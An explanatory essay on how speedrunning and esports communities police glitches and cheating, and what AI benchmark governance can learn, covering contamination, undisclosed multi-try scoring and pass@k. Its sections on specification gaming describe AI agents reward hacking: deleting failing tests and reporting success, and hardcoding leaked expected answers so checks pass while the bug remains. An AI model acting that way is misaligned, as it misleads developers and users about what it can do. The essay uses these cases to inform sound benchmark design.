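# How competitive gaming communities police exploits, and what AI benchmark governance can learn

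## How game records and AI leaderboards work

Speedrunning is completing a video game, or a defined part of one, as fast as possible under agreed rules. Players, called runners, record their attempts and submit the videos to a public leaderboard, where volunteers check and rank them. The main leaderboard site, speedrun.com, holds more than 5.4 million runs and has 2.4 million registered users, according to *We Call This Controller Skip*, an overview of speedrunning for AI researchers (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025).

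AI developers also compete on leaderboards, which rank systems by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. In both gaming and AI, people argue over whether a trick was fair and what to do when a top-ranked result turns out to be false. Speedrunners have been settling such arguments for about thirty years, mostly in public and without pay.

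### One speedrun, from attempt to rank

The speedrun.com leaderboard for Nintendo's 1985 game Super Mario Bros. has nearly 10,000 runs by about 2,000 players. A fairly ordinary entry, *Any% in 4m 57s 643ms*, shows the steps behind a game record.

Before playing, the runner picks a category, a set of rules that defines one separately ranked competition within a game. This runner picked any%. An any% run goes from a defined starting state to a defined ending state by any means the community's general rules permit, however much of the game is left undone (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021, *Automating Speedrun Routing*). A 100% run must meet every objective before reaching the ending state. Glitchless runs exclude glitches, which are behaviour the programmers did not intend, such as passing through a wall, though communities disagree about exactly what counts as a glitch. Categories can also be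 combined, and The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time has both a glitchless any% board and a glitchless 100% board. Each game's players set these rules themselves, often by poll, and a new category usually becomes official only once several runners want to compete in it.

Leaderboards also define when timing starts and stops, because times measured under different rules can't be ranked together. In Super Mario Bros., timing starts on the frame when 400 appears in the top right corner and stops on the frame when all the characters vanish after Mario touches the axe at the end of the last level. A Japanese community used to time the same game from pressing the Start button to the last line of the princess's closing speech. One run from 2008 is correctly timed at 5:14 under that rule and at 5:00.233 under the current one.

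The runner usually fails many times before submitting a video of a successful attempt. This runner also linked to recordings of the sessions containing those attempts. A moderator, usually a volunteer who plays the game, checks the submission. Speedrun.com's *Moderation Rules* generally give moderators 21 days. Under these rules, someone should watch the whole of any run that takes first place, but a sample may be enough for a less notable time. The official time comes from the video, never from the runner's on-screen timer, because a person starts and stops that timer by hand.

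In this case the moderator checked the run carefully even though it ranked only 122nd. The moderator noted that level 8-2 had no lag frame (a frame on which the console falls behind), retimed the run to 4:57.643, and asked the runner to watch the audio quality in future. The site then published the run with its category, game version, console and rank.

The margins are even smaller at the top of the same board. GamesRadar+ reported in *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world record*, on 2 November 2026, that the runner Niftski had reached 4:54.299 on a Halloween livestream. That is two frames slower than the perfect run. Niftski had earlier put the perfect time at 4:54.265, in Guinness World Records' *American gamer beats Super Mario Bros in just 4 min 54 sec*, and the difference of 0.034 seconds matches two frames at about sixty frames a second.

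Runners explore such limits with tool-assisted speedruns (TAS). A person writes the inputs frame by frame, without AI search, and software plays them back with perfect timing. Cook and colleagues point out that a human can match the best TAS but never beat it, since anyone could copy the human's inputs into a new TAS. Leaderboards therefore keep TAS and human runs separate. The need for this was less clear in 2003, when a Japanese player, Morimoto, posted a TAS of Super Mario Bros. 3 without labeling it as one. Many viewers took it for live play and felt cheated when Morimoto explained, although the missing label was the only thing wrong with the run.

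### From Doom files to speedrun.com

The way runners prove their times has changed more than once. Twin Galaxies, an arcade record-keeper, had published times since 1982 but often kept the videos private, so other players could not see how someone had set a record. Doom, released in 1993, changed that by letting players record "demos", small files that contain only the player's inputs. Anyone could download a demo and watch the run replayed in their own copy of the game. In November 1994, a website named COMPET-N began ranking Doom times from these demos. Quake had demos too, and in April 1998 two Quake sites merged to form Speed Demos Archive.

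Several years later the archive began accepting runs of other games. Most of these had no demo feature, so runners submitted video instead of input files. Video is weaker proof because it shows what appeared on the screen but not how it got there. A dishonest runner can splice, which means joining footage of different attempts and presenting it as one valid run. The archive responded with peer review. Under Speed Demos Archive's *Verification Guidelines*, reviewers look for breaks in continuity, cheat codes and controllers that press buttons automatically. They also judge the quality of the run, so they may reject a world record in a game that few people have tried to optimise and accept a run slower than the record in a game with many competitors.

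The archive worked more like a journal than a league table, displaying only the fastest run of each game. Speedrun.com, which opened in 2014, had looser submission requirements and ranked every runner, and most communities moved there.

### How esports differs

A speedrunner plays alone against the clock and can discard a bad attempt. In esports, opponents play each other live, online or on a stage, and cheating by one side immediately hurts the other. Referees therefore have to rule during the match or soon after it, whereas a speedrun moderator can take three weeks to decide and a community can reopen a record years later.

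Money and ownership also matter more in esports than in speedrunning. A publisher owns the game, can change it between tournaments, and has a say in who may hold them. Riot Games, which publishes League of Legends, runs the game's top leagues itself, while Valve, which publishes Counter-Strike, leaves most large events to outside organisers. The organiser writes the rulebook, hires the officials and pays the prizes, so it can enforce its rules by withholding prize money, an option speedrun moderators mostly lack.

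### One benchmark score, from tasks to rank

Benchmarks are older than speedruns. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces them to the early 1960s, when several American laboratories were building machines to read handwriting and each tested its method on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the 1,800 characters on punch cards that any laboratory could use. One published method had recorded 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters, but Highleyman and Kamentsky's reconstruction of it scored only 19.6% on the shared cards. The gap is a strong argument for a common test. A later experiment on the same cards trained a system on the writing of 40 people and tested it on the other ten, probably the first time that anyone divided a dataset in this way. Keeping test data separate still matters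 because a system that has already seen the test can pass it from memory.

A modern result depends on more components. A hypothetical benchmark might have 500 tasks, each consisting of a program with a known bug and automatic checks that pass only when the bug is gone. The tester runs the model inside a harness, the software around a model during a test, including its tools, prompts, time limits and retries. Here the harness supplies a bug report and a command line. The model reads files, edits them and runs the program, and the full record of what it read, wrote and ran is called its trajectory. When the model stops, a scoring script runs the checks. If 310 tasks pass, the score is 62%, and the leaderboard shows that figure next to the model's name.

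A score of 62% on 500 tasks depends on both the model and the harness. The same model would probably score higher with three tries per task instead of one, or with an hour instead of ten minutes. The score is also an estimate, because another 500 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different result. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A one-point lead on such a leaderboard could easily be due to chance.

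A speedrun has no error bar of this sort because the record is an achievement in itself. The run took 4:57.643, and nobody needs that time to predict how fast the runner would finish some other game. A benchmark score is evidence of an ability beyond the test. People have already fixed the 500 bugs in the example, so the score interests them only for what it suggests about bugs that are still there. A score can therefore be genuine, in that the model did produce the answers, and still be worthless because it doesn't show how well the model would fix other bugs.

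Developers still care about their rank. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes technology executives quoting their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders, and an upset on reasoning benchmarks that shook stock markets worldwide. The essay also gives a scientific reason to look at rank. In image recognition during the 2010s, accuracy varied between datasets, but the order of the models stayed much the same. Rankings have since become less stable. Models now train on huge collections of web text that outsiders can't inspect. Many leaderboards also combine scores from several tests, and adding a few weak models to such a leaderboard can change the order of the strongest ones.

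### Three ways a score misleads

Contamination occurs when the data a model was trained on, or material it can look up during the test, contains test questions or answers. Suppose a developer trains a model on a large copy of the web that includes a student forum with the answers to a chemistry benchmark. The model scores 90% on that benchmark but 70% on new questions of equal difficulty. This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing about it. In a milder form, the model has trained on material similar to the test. The Max Planck essay compares such a model to a weaker student who prepared better for the exam.

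Leaderboards can also mislead when developers don't disclose their test-time methods. Test-time compute is computation spent while answering, for example on longer reasoning or on many attempts. Suppose two developers enter equally good models in a mathematics benchmark. One submits the first answer to each question. The other generates five answers, uses a checking program to pick a correct one if there is one, and doesn't mention this. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of being right and the checker never errs, the first developer scores about 40% and the second about 92%, since 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. Real attempts at the same question tend to fail together, so the true gain would be smaller, but it could still decide which developer ranks higher. Generating five answers is a legitimate method, but as with Morimoto's video, the harm comes from not labeling it.

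Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a scoring rule without doing what the rule was meant to measure. A developer can do this. For example, if a leaderboard ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, a company might notice that visitors prefer long answers and train its model to pad its answers. An AI system can also do it without the developer's direction, which is called reward hacking. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the failing tests and report success. This may surprise the developer, and it has no real counterpart in speedrunning, where people look for the loopholes themselves.

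By that definition, many any% runs are also specification gaming. The rule is to reach the ending, and the runner does so by going through a wall instead of walking through the levels. Speedrunners call this an exploit, a use of the game that its designers did not intend, and whether it is allowed depends on the category. Cheating means breaking the rules of the competition itself, usually while hiding it. The any% runner misleads nobody, because the record isn't meant to show anything outside the game. The agent that deletes its tests may not have broken a written rule either, but its score no longer measures whether it can repair software.

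### The parts of policing

Keeping a leaderboard honest involves several jobs, described here in roughly the order they apply to a disputed result. Somebody has to write rules defining what counts as finishing and which tricks are banned. If people want to compete under different rules, their results go in separate categories. Each entry then needs evidence, such as a video, an input file or a trajectory. If the evidence looks odd, somebody has to investigate, which takes more time and different skills than a routine check.

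Some investigations find a flaw in the game or test but no dishonesty, and the remedy is a patch, a new rule or a corrected question. When an investigation finds cheating, the community needs penalties, a way to hear appeals and a way to correct the leaderboard. Ownership comes last in this order, but it affects every earlier step because it determines who may write the rules, who can overrule them and who pays for the work. Volunteers do the work on speedrun.com. An AI benchmark may belong to a university group, a firm that sells testing, or a developer whose own model is on the leaderboard.

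## When using a glitch is fair play

Runners once needed about 53 minutes to finish the 2002 crime game Grand Theft Auto: Vice City in its any% category. Then they found a glitch that skips almost straight to the closing credits, and the record fell to about 12 minutes. Many outsiders find it backwards that the community accepted these runs, which skip most of the game, but generally rejects a run on a modified console even if the runner plays every mission.

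*Code is Law* (Hemmingsen, 2020) argues that using a glitch can be fair play in a speedrun because speedrunners use existing software to play a game of their own, with its own goal and rules. Hemmingsen calls this a metagame. The programmers built the software but did not write the metagame's rules, so their intentions don't bind the runner, just as the builder of a swimming pool doesn't set the rules for races held there.

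### Code as physics

Hemmingsen compares a video game's code to the laws of nature, though people often think of it as the game's rules. A player can break a rule, but no player can make a game do something its code makes impossible. If a character passes through a wall, the wall was always passable at that spot, even if the programmers believed it was solid.

*Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) sorts 237 glitches in four Mario games by the programming weakness behind each one. In one glitch, from Super Mario 64, Mario picks up a rabbit and stands with his back to a wall. The game checks that he is in bounds while he holds the rabbit, but when he puts it down, the game shifts him back a few pixels and doesn't check again. The console is still carrying out its instructions exactly when runners use this shift to get through locked doors.

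If code is physics, then using a glitch is like inventing a new technique in a sport. Hemmingsen's example is the Fosbury Flop. Before Dick Fosbury, no high jumper had thought to use physics that way to clear the bar, and doing so broke no rule. The flop worked better than the older styles, and anyone who wants to be competitive now has to use it.

Hemmingsen argues that walking through a wall in a game differs only in degree from a new way of jumping, although it seems much more drastic. The games scholar James Newman had compared skipping parts of a game to cutting out half of a race. Hemmingsen's explanation is that real physics is complete, so no rugby player will ever discover a technique for walking through an opponent. Game physics is rough and works only while players behave as the programmers expected, so testing its limits has stranger results.

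The principle that anything the code permits is fair explains why speedrunners allow glitches, but not why they ban modified consoles or rewriting the code so that the game opens on its ending. To explain these bans, Hemmingsen draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who held that playing a game means accepting a less efficient way of reaching the goal. Golfers use a club when they could carry the ball to the hole, and speedrunners likewise accept the limits of the controller. Many of their strictest rules therefore concern how the player interacts with the game, and they ban altered code, modified hardware and controllers with a button that automatically repeats presses. Hemmingsen also counts it as illegal to tilt the cartridge in its slot, which can cause useful glitches in The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time.

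The line between fair play and cheating can be fine when runners manipulate randomness. In Final Fantasy VII, opening and closing the menu at certain places changes hidden values and lets the player avoid "random" fights. The rules allow this, and runners admire the knowledge behind it. But runners can't use a separate program during a run to read similar values from the console's memory, even if it helps them do much the same thing.

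Runners draw the line roughly here. For *Born to Run*, Brewer (2017) interviewed six of them and read 45 forum threads about cheating. One interviewee called opening a command line to make a character run faster "straight up cheating" and said glitches were completely different. The line varies by community, though. Most ban scripts, which let one key trigger a series of inputs, but the Half-Life communities allow them.

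Some glitches also make it hard to say what counts as altering the code. Forward and colleagues describe a 45-second run of Super Mario World in which the runner throws shells and places objects with pixel precision until the console's memory holds the address of the closing credits. A bug then makes the console jump to that address, and the game ends before Mario has completed a level. Hemmingsen says that using a glitch is like reading a book's words in a different order, while hacking is like changing the words. This run comes close to changing the words, but it is legal because the runner used an ordinary controller, which suggests that the ban on hacking is about how players access the code.

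### The puzzle of cheat codes

The ban on cheat codes is harder to explain. The programmers put the codes in the original game and players enter them with the ordinary controller, so neither the physics argument nor the controller rule excludes them. In Grand Theft Auto IV, a player can restore health by dialing a number on the character's phone, but every category bans this. Yet Ocarina of Time runners may use a glitch that makes the hero, Link, practically invincible. If cheat codes were banned because they remove the need for skill, the glitch should be banned too.

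Hemmingsen ranks three values in what he calls the ethos of speedrunning, the spirit behind its written rules. Skill, which explains the ban on special controllers, ranks below the community's collective knowledge of the game. Runners accepted the Vice City glitch, even though it removed most of the driving and shooting, because it reflected the best understanding of the game that anyone had reached. Knowledge ranks below subversion, the wish to play against the designers' intentions. Cheat codes fail on subversion because they are shortcuts that the designers meant players to take.

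The ranking is the weakest part of the argument. Super Mario Bros. has Warp Zones, hidden areas from which Mario can skip whole worlds. The designers built them as shortcuts, they spare runners a lot of difficult play, and any% runners use them all the time. If shortcuts were unacceptable because designers intended them, Warp Zones would have to be banned. Brewer suggests a simpler reason for banning cheat codes: they are no fun to watch. Brewer lists trust, entertainment and skill as the things runners care about, and does not include subversion.

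The physics argument doesn't depend on the ranking, though. A runner can accept that the programmers' intentions aren't binding without feeling honour-bound to defy them.

### The trouble with glitchless runs

Runners in a glitchless category agree to give up some of what the code permits, but the physics argument doesn't determine which parts. Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, wants a principle that would settle what belongs in such a run. Hemmingsen doesn't think there is much of a principle to find. On this view, "glitchless" means leaving out certain glitches to preserve challenges players enjoy, and the unrestricted category remains the main event, like freestyle in swimming.

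Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* offers one possible answer by distinguishing a game's implicit rules from its explicit ones. Implicit rules are what an ordinary player assumes about the game's world, such as that Link can't walk through doors in *Ocarina of Time*. Explicit rules are what the code does. The code usually stops Link at doors too, but a well-timed sideways hop can push him slightly into the Door of Time, and from there he can jump through it and skip the first three dungeons. Scully-Blaker concludes that speedrunners break implicit rules but can't be cheating under the explicit ones, because nobody can break those.

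Ricksand finds both halves too vague for a rulebook. It is unclear who the ordinary player is or what that player expects from a fantasy world, since Ocarina of Time has a dungeon full of false walls that Link must walk through. If the explicit rules include everything in the code, they also include the cheat codes.

Ricksand gets further with a distinction borrowed from a YouTube video by the speedrunner EZScape. A glitch is an unintended mechanic with an unintended result. An exploit, in this narrower sense of the word, is an intended mechanic with an unintended result. Three tricks from Ocarina of Time show the difference:

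- **Damage boost.** Link jumps off a ledge carrying a bomb, which explodes in mid-air and throws him farther than he could jump. The designers meant explosions to push him. They did not mean him to reach distant ledges that way, so this is an exploit.
- **Deathwarp.** When Link dies, the game revives him at a set place. A runner who wants to be there kills him on purpose. Death and revival work as the designers planned, and using them as transport is the exploit.
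- **Clipping through a wall.** The game tries to keep Link out of solid objects, and the runner finds a position where it fails. Nobody designed that, so it is a glitch.

The distinction classifies these tricks clearly, but it doesn't settle whether a glitchless run should allow exploits. Ricksand looks for an answer in three theories from the philosophy of sport.

Formalists hold that a game is nothing more than its rules, so anyone who breaks them has stopped playing it. If the code is the rulebook, all three tricks are legal because the code permits them, and so are cheat codes. A formalist could instead treat the leaderboard's written rules as the rulebook, but then formalism only implies that runners should obey the existing rules and doesn't help decide what those rules should be.

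Conventionalists judge whether a glitch is fair by what the players have agreed. Deathwarping or clipping is fair only if the runners of that category accept it. This fits what speedrunners do and keeps cheat codes out, but it gives no grounds for criticising an agreement. If the players change their minds next year, the same run could go from disqualified to world record.

Interpretivists judge each practice by what the game is for and which skills it should test. This standard rightly rules out clipping, but it also rules out damage boosts and deathwarps, since players are plainly meant to avoid standing next to a bomb or dying. It even counts against speedrunning itself, because finishing as fast as possible isn't the purpose of most games. Runners could reply that they are playing a different game with a different purpose, but then they have to decide for themselves what that purpose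 is, which returns them to conventionalism.

Ricksand's own proposal is that a trick is legal if using it doesn't contradict how the game's fictional world works. Explosions push people in Link's world, so the damage boost is fine. No law of nature there makes him visit the dungeons in order, so he can skip around. But he can't pass through solid walls. Ricksand admits that the test is useless for abstract games such as puzzles, and that a stubborn fan could call any glitch magic. The test would also disqualify most existing glitchless runs, which Ricksand thinks is worth it for consistency.

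Runners would probably disagree. They want a common standard so that they can race each other, and a principle that disqualifies most of the runs on the leaderboard is a poor way to get one.

### A list settled by vote

Ocarina of Time players voted on a list of techniques instead. *Submission #8036* (SwordlessLink, 2023), the notes to a tool-assisted glitchless run, quotes the rules as of February 2023. The rules describe the definition of a glitch as a "gray area" and themselves as imperfect. Their stated purpose is to have everyone follow the same rules so that players can compare times. They allow damage boosts and deathwarps but ban clipping, as EZScape's distinction would.

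The harder cases show why the players needed a list. Their guiding idea was "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." A runner may therefore leave the map, as long as no glitch got Link out there. Link may enter the final tower of Ganon's Castle by touching a bit of its entrance that sticks out below a magic barrier, because the developers left it exposed. But a runner may not kill the boss Bongo Bongo by dropping a bomb from the room above. The boss has not yet run its first update, so the game puts its vulnerable part at the zero point of the map, where the bomb can hit it. Few people could classify that trick by watching it, so the players who drew up the rules had to know how the program worked.

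The philosopher Dixon, who objected that conventions are arbitrary, could cite the changing rules for *Ocarina of Time* speedruns. An older list on the game's ZeldaSpeedRuns page, where the latest run dates from January 2018, bans leaving the map and skipping the trials in Ganon's Castle. The 2023 rules allow both, but they ban opening underwater chests in iron boots, which used to be legal. The older list also bans some results, such as getting a certain item too early, whereas the newer rules are meant to judge only the technique. The best time on the older page is 3:35:29, and by February 2023 the record was 2:12:14. Better routes and better play may explain some of that improvement, but the two runs followed different rules under the same category name. The community later added a second category for people who wanted a run that felt more glitchless.

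Other players of the same game have set different limits. One community races a version that shuffles the locations of items, and its Standard rules ban damage boosting, according to the OoT Randomizer Wiki. Another of its rulesets bans glitches but allows one, the ground jump, because the legal alternative is so difficult. That exception is based on what people can reasonably perform, not on a theory of what a glitch is.

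Brewer followed a similar argument among Pokémon runners. In Pokémon Red and Blue, a player who talks to the owner of the bicycle shop without a voucher and then presses B can make text appear instantly instead of letter by letter, which saves a lot of time. Most people in the first discussion wanted to allow the glitch. Months later, the moderators asked whether it belonged in the glitchless category, and players posted answers on a five-point agreement scale. The majority said no, so the moderators created a "No Major Glitches" category that allowed the glitch. Brewer adds that some players have more influence in such debates than others, since well-known runners with large audiences often start the discussion and run the vote.

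These votes are arbitrary in the way Dixon feared, but this does little harm because most voters also race and anyone can read the list before starting. A runner who dislikes the outcome can look for others who want to race under different rules.

### Why esports can't be so relaxed

That tolerance depends on the glitch not harming other players. Brewer notes a common view among gamers that cheating requires a victim, another player who loses out. A speedrunner who discovers a glitch takes only a leaderboard place from other runners, who can watch the video and learn the trick. In an esports match, a team that discovers a spot from which it can shoot without being hit wins the round before its opponents have time to learn the trick.

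Esports organisers therefore often ban the deliberate use of bugs. Riot has long prohibited professional League of Legends players from deliberately using an in-game bug to gain an advantage, and its officials decide whether a feature is working as Riot intended. The rule depends on the developer's intention, which Hemmingsen thinks speedrunners can ignore. Some scholars go further and treat the developer as the rule-maker in esports. Hemmingsen doubts this for esports and is sure it is wrong for speedrunning. Professional teams cannot choose to stay on an old version when a developer removes a useful glitch, but speedrunners often do, a habit that Scully-Blaker (2018), in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, compares to running a museum.

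Even under an outright ban, officials have to decide what counts as a bug. Quake players, for example, discovered that they could fire explosives to launch themselves to places they could not otherwise reach. An official could call this a bug or a clever use of a weapon that works properly, which is EZScape's question again.

### An agent that passes without solving

Suppose a task in a bug-fixing benchmark is to repair a shop's program that charges the wrong postage on heavy parcels. The automatic checks run the program on parcels of 12, 15 and 20 kilograms and compare its charges with the correct ones. The agent comes across a file of expected charges that the benchmark's makers left accessible. It adds three lines to the program, one for each parcel, that return the charges in the file. Every check passes, but the program still charges the wrong postage on a 17-kilogram parcel.

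If the rules require only that a task's checks pass, a formalist would say the agent has solved it. Treating the code as physics gives the same answer, because the software let the agent read the file. This may be a good reason not to accuse the developer of wrongdoing. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, distinguishes reward hacking from cheating for a similar reason. But neither view shows that the program now works.

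Conventionalism works less well for benchmarks than for games. If every AI developer on the leaderboard agreed to let agents copy expected answers, they would compete on equal terms, and none could complain of unfair treatment by a rival. But the shop owner who picks an agent from the leaderboard would still be badly misled, and had no say in the agreement. Speedrunners can settle their rules among themselves because the results matter mainly to them, but benchmark scores are for people outside the competition, so developers can't do the same.

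Interpretivism works much better for benchmarks than for glitchless runs. Most games were never meant to be finished as fast as possible, but a bug-fixing benchmark is meant to show how well an agent repairs software, and its makers can write that down. Copying the answers defeats that purpose even if no rule forbids it.

An agent still doesn't have to solve each task the way the makers had in mind. Suppose it replaces the faulty postage calculation with a well-tested one from a public library. The makers may never have thought of that, but every parcel now gets the right charge, so the solution should count, just as the Fosbury Flop did in the high jump. A useful test is whether the same method would work on a similar bug with no answer file and no checks. Replacing the calculation passes that test, but copying three numbers doesn't.

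Some cases will still be borderline. For instance, an agent might find the original programmers' fix online, which a good engineer would sometimes do too, but which can also amount to looking up the answer. Benchmark makers will need lists of permitted and banned techniques, much like Ocarina of Time's, but they can check each entry against the benchmark's purpose and should change any that conflict with it.

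### What a record and a score each claim

The 12-minute any% record for Vice City is valid no matter how much of the game it skips. Skipping most of the missions makes the time a weaker measure of driving and shooting skill, so players who cared about those skills set up a separate category without the glitch.

A benchmark score is misleading when the agent passes tasks without using the ability being tested. Suppose agent A passes 310 of the 500 bug-repair tasks (62%) and agent B passes 275 (55%). If A copied the expected answers for 90 of its tasks, while all of B's repairs are real, then A has repaired only 220 programs, or 44%. On new bugs of the same kind, with no answers to copy, we should expect A to fix about 44% and B about 55%, so the leaderboard ranks the worse agent first.

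A Vice City speedrunning record would stand even if the champion turned out to be hopeless at every other game, although people may also admire record holders for their skill and infer what else they could do. A company whose agent topped a bug-fixing benchmark, however, would have nothing to boast about if the agent couldn't fix other bugs.

### Loophole-finding under its own name

Finding the answer file took some ability, though, and that ability may be worth recording. Forward and colleagues point out that any% runners use methods much like those of people who attack computer systems, but with different aims. An agent that is good at noticing what a program fails to check could be valuable to a security team and dangerous in the wrong hands.

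The 90 copied answers could appear beside A's 44% as a separate figure, as long as they don't count toward the repair score. That figure would mostly measure the agent's tendency to exploit loopholes, since nobody asked it to look for them. A test of its ability to find loopholes would have to ask for them. Otherwise, an agent that could find the file but chose to do the repair honestly would look incompetent. A developer might reasonably want a high score on the ability test and a tendency close to zero.

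Such a test could hide known flaws in a set of practice benchmarks and count how many the agent reports. It should also give credit for flaws that nobody planted, because finding something the makers overlooked is better evidence that an agent can do it again elsewhere. Hemmingsen suspects that a glitch left in a game on purpose is closer to a cheat code than to a real glitch. The test should count each loophole once, so an agent that copied 90 answers out of one file should get one point.

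## Separate categories for different tools, methods and budgets

Testing loophole-finding separately from program repair follows a long-standing practice in speedrunning. When a game's players disagree over a new trick, they often give it its own leaderboard. People can then keep using the trick without making everyone else's times uncompetitive.

Super Mario World had such a split. The game counts exits, the points at which Mario completes a level, and for years the fastest known route to the end used 11 exits and took about ten minutes. In January 2015 the player SethBling reached the closing credits on a console in just under six minutes with the credits warp, which other runners later refined into the 45-second run. Comparing the ten-minute and 45-second times doesn't show which runner is better, because one is completing levels and the other is arranging shells. The leaderboard now ranks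 the two kinds of run separately, as 11 Exit and 0 Exit.

A ban would have discarded the discovery, and a single leaderboard would have forced anyone who wanted a good rank to skip the levels. According to Groß and colleagues, when a glitch makes a game trivial, players usually either ban it from an existing category or create a separate glitchless category.

Smaller differences don't need a separate ranking. Speedrun.com's *Moderation Rules* recommend subcategories for runs that people can't compare directly, and variables for runs that they mostly can. A variable is a label on each run that readers can use to sort a shared table. If a game loads a second faster on one console than on another, a console label is enough, because the route and the skills are the same. The credits warp changes nearly everything the runner does, so it needs its own ranking. For similar reasons, some games with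 random maps have separate rankings for runs on a map chosen in advance and runs on a fresh one.

### Tools that do the playing

Tool-assisted speedruns have separate leaderboards because no live player can beat the best of them. The standards for entries also differ. TASVideos, the main archive of tool-assisted runs, documents how fast a game can be completed. It expects a submission aimed at speed to match or beat every known record, including records set live, unless emulation makes that impossible. Its judges reject runs that they could easily improve by a large amount. For live leaderboards, which rank people, Speedrun.com advises moderators to accept even a first playthrough, as long as the player finished it in one sitting and was trying to be quick.

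Turbo controllers, whose buttons repeat presses automatically, are a milder case. A console that reads its controller sixty times a second can register at most thirty presses a second, because the button has to come up between them. A turbo button can reach that limit, while a skilled player manages perhaps ten. Speedrun.com bars turbo by default because of this kind of advantage, so a newcomer who hasn't read a game's rules can assume it is banned. A game's community can still allow it, for example if players find button-mashing tedious or painful, but should then normally track it with a variable.

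The difference between live and prepared play also arises in AI testing. *SpeedrunBench*, by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, tests how fast AI agents can complete video games, sometimes by playing live and sometimes by editing a complete list of inputs, as the author of a tool-assisted run does. All the agents used the same harness. On the first level of SuperTux, a free game resembling Super Mario Bros., eleven agents were given a working run of 9,498 frames to improve, and the best cut it to 8,412. When the agents had to find a route themselves, three never reached the goal, but the slowest of the other eight needed only 2,405 frames. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9,428 frames when given the working run and 1,844 without it.

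The agents probably refined the slow route they had been given instead of looking for a better one. Whatever the cause, a table that mixed the two settings would mostly show which agents had started with somebody else's run. Fujinuma and colleagues also found that the budget within each turn affected the result more than the choice of model did.

### Why Counter-Strike could not split

Players in Counter-Strike 2 shoot accurately only when almost still. To shoot while running left, a player releases the left key, taps the right key to stop, and fires. This technique, called counter-strafing, takes long practice to time well. In July 2024 the equipment maker Razer introduced Snap Tap, a keyboard mode in which the newest key press overrides the older one, so the player can stop by tapping right while still holding left. Razer was responding to a similar mode from its rival Wooting, according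 to Dexerto's *Valve cracks down on CS2 input automation & SOCD Snap Tap exploits*. The features spread quickly. esports.gg listed 39 professionals using one at that summer's tournament in Cologne, compared with at most ten at each of four other events.

On 19 August, Valve, the game's publisher, barred scripts or hardware that get around coordination and reaction time, which it called core skills (announcement reproduced in Valerie, 2024, *Valve is cracking down on Snap Tap keyboards and more binds*). At first the ban applied only on Valve's own servers, where Valve removed violators from the match. Valve also disabled key settings that combine several movement or attack commands in one press.

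Valve had dealt with an earlier dispute differently. Players used scripts to jump and throw a grenade at exactly the right moment, and these throws became so important that Valve changed the game to let everyone make them reliably without a script. A speedrunning community usually can't do this because, unlike Valve, it doesn't own the game.

The tournament organiser ESL followed with its own ban on 29 August, Dexerto's *CS2 pro team loses match after SnapTap rule forces them to forfeit* reports. Soon afterwards, the team HEROIC beat NIP 13–10 on the first map of a best-of-three match, but ESL overturned the result because one HEROIC player had Snap Tap switched on. HEROIC won the second map and lost the third. Without the ruling, it would have won the match after two maps, according to GINX TV, which also quotes the player apologising and saying that he had left the mode on by accident.

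A speedrun leaderboard could have labeled runs by keyboard and let players use whichever they liked. A label wouldn't have helped NIP, whose players were facing opponents who used the keyboard in question. Separate competitions for each type of keyboard would have divided the teams and the audience, so Valve had to choose one rule for everybody. AI systems take most benchmarks alone, like speedrunners, so their testers can allow a wider range of methods.

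### Trying a question more than once

The simplest aid to an AI model is another try. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 0.3 chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try, its chance of getting at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, in five tries and about 0.97 in ten. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of tries, so an ordinary score from one answer per question is pass@1.

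The formula applies to each question separately, and putting a model's average score into it can give a badly wrong result. Suppose one model has a 30% chance on every question, while another has a 60% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest. Both average 30% on a single try. With five tries, the first reaches 83%, but the second reaches about 49%, because more tries don't help on questions it can't answer.

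Pass@k also assumes that there is a way to identify the right answer among the k answers. That is reasonable for a program with trustworthy tests, but a user who gets five different answers to a medical question still has to pick one.

Majority voting needs no checker, because the model answers several times and submits its most common answer. This helps if the model tends towards the right answer and hurts if it tends towards a particular wrong one. In the figures below, each try at a question is assumed to produce either the right answer or the same wrong one.

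| Chance of being right on one try | At least one of five is right | Most of five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |

In the first row, the same five answers would score 83% or 16%, depending on how the tester counted them. Voting does better when the wrong answers differ from one another, because two matching correct answers may then be enough to win.

### The Grok 3 charts

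Majority voting was the subject of a public dispute in February 2025, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3. xAI's chart for AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, showed Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. But Grok 3's top score, 93.3%, came from a majority vote over 64 answers (cons@64). The chart gave no 64-answer score for o3-mini-high, which beat Grok 3 on single answers.

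OpenAI employees complained. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts of the same kind, although those compared OpenAI's own models with each other. He was right that OpenAI had also published scores obtained by different methods. In September 2024, it reported that its o1 model scored 74% on that year's AIME with one answer per question, 83% by voting over 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring system chose from 1,000. These figures were not false, and it was reasonable to publish all three. xAI's chart was misleading because it compared one model's score with voting to another model's score with a single answer.

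Stating the number of attempts is useful even when the single-try score is missing. In his notes on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the model scored 99.2% on a reverse engineering test within four attempts. If those attempts were separate, with no feedback in between, the single-try score was at least about 70%, since 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.992, and could have been nearly 99%. Without the label, a reader would have assumed the higher figure.

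### How ARC Prize came to publish two scores

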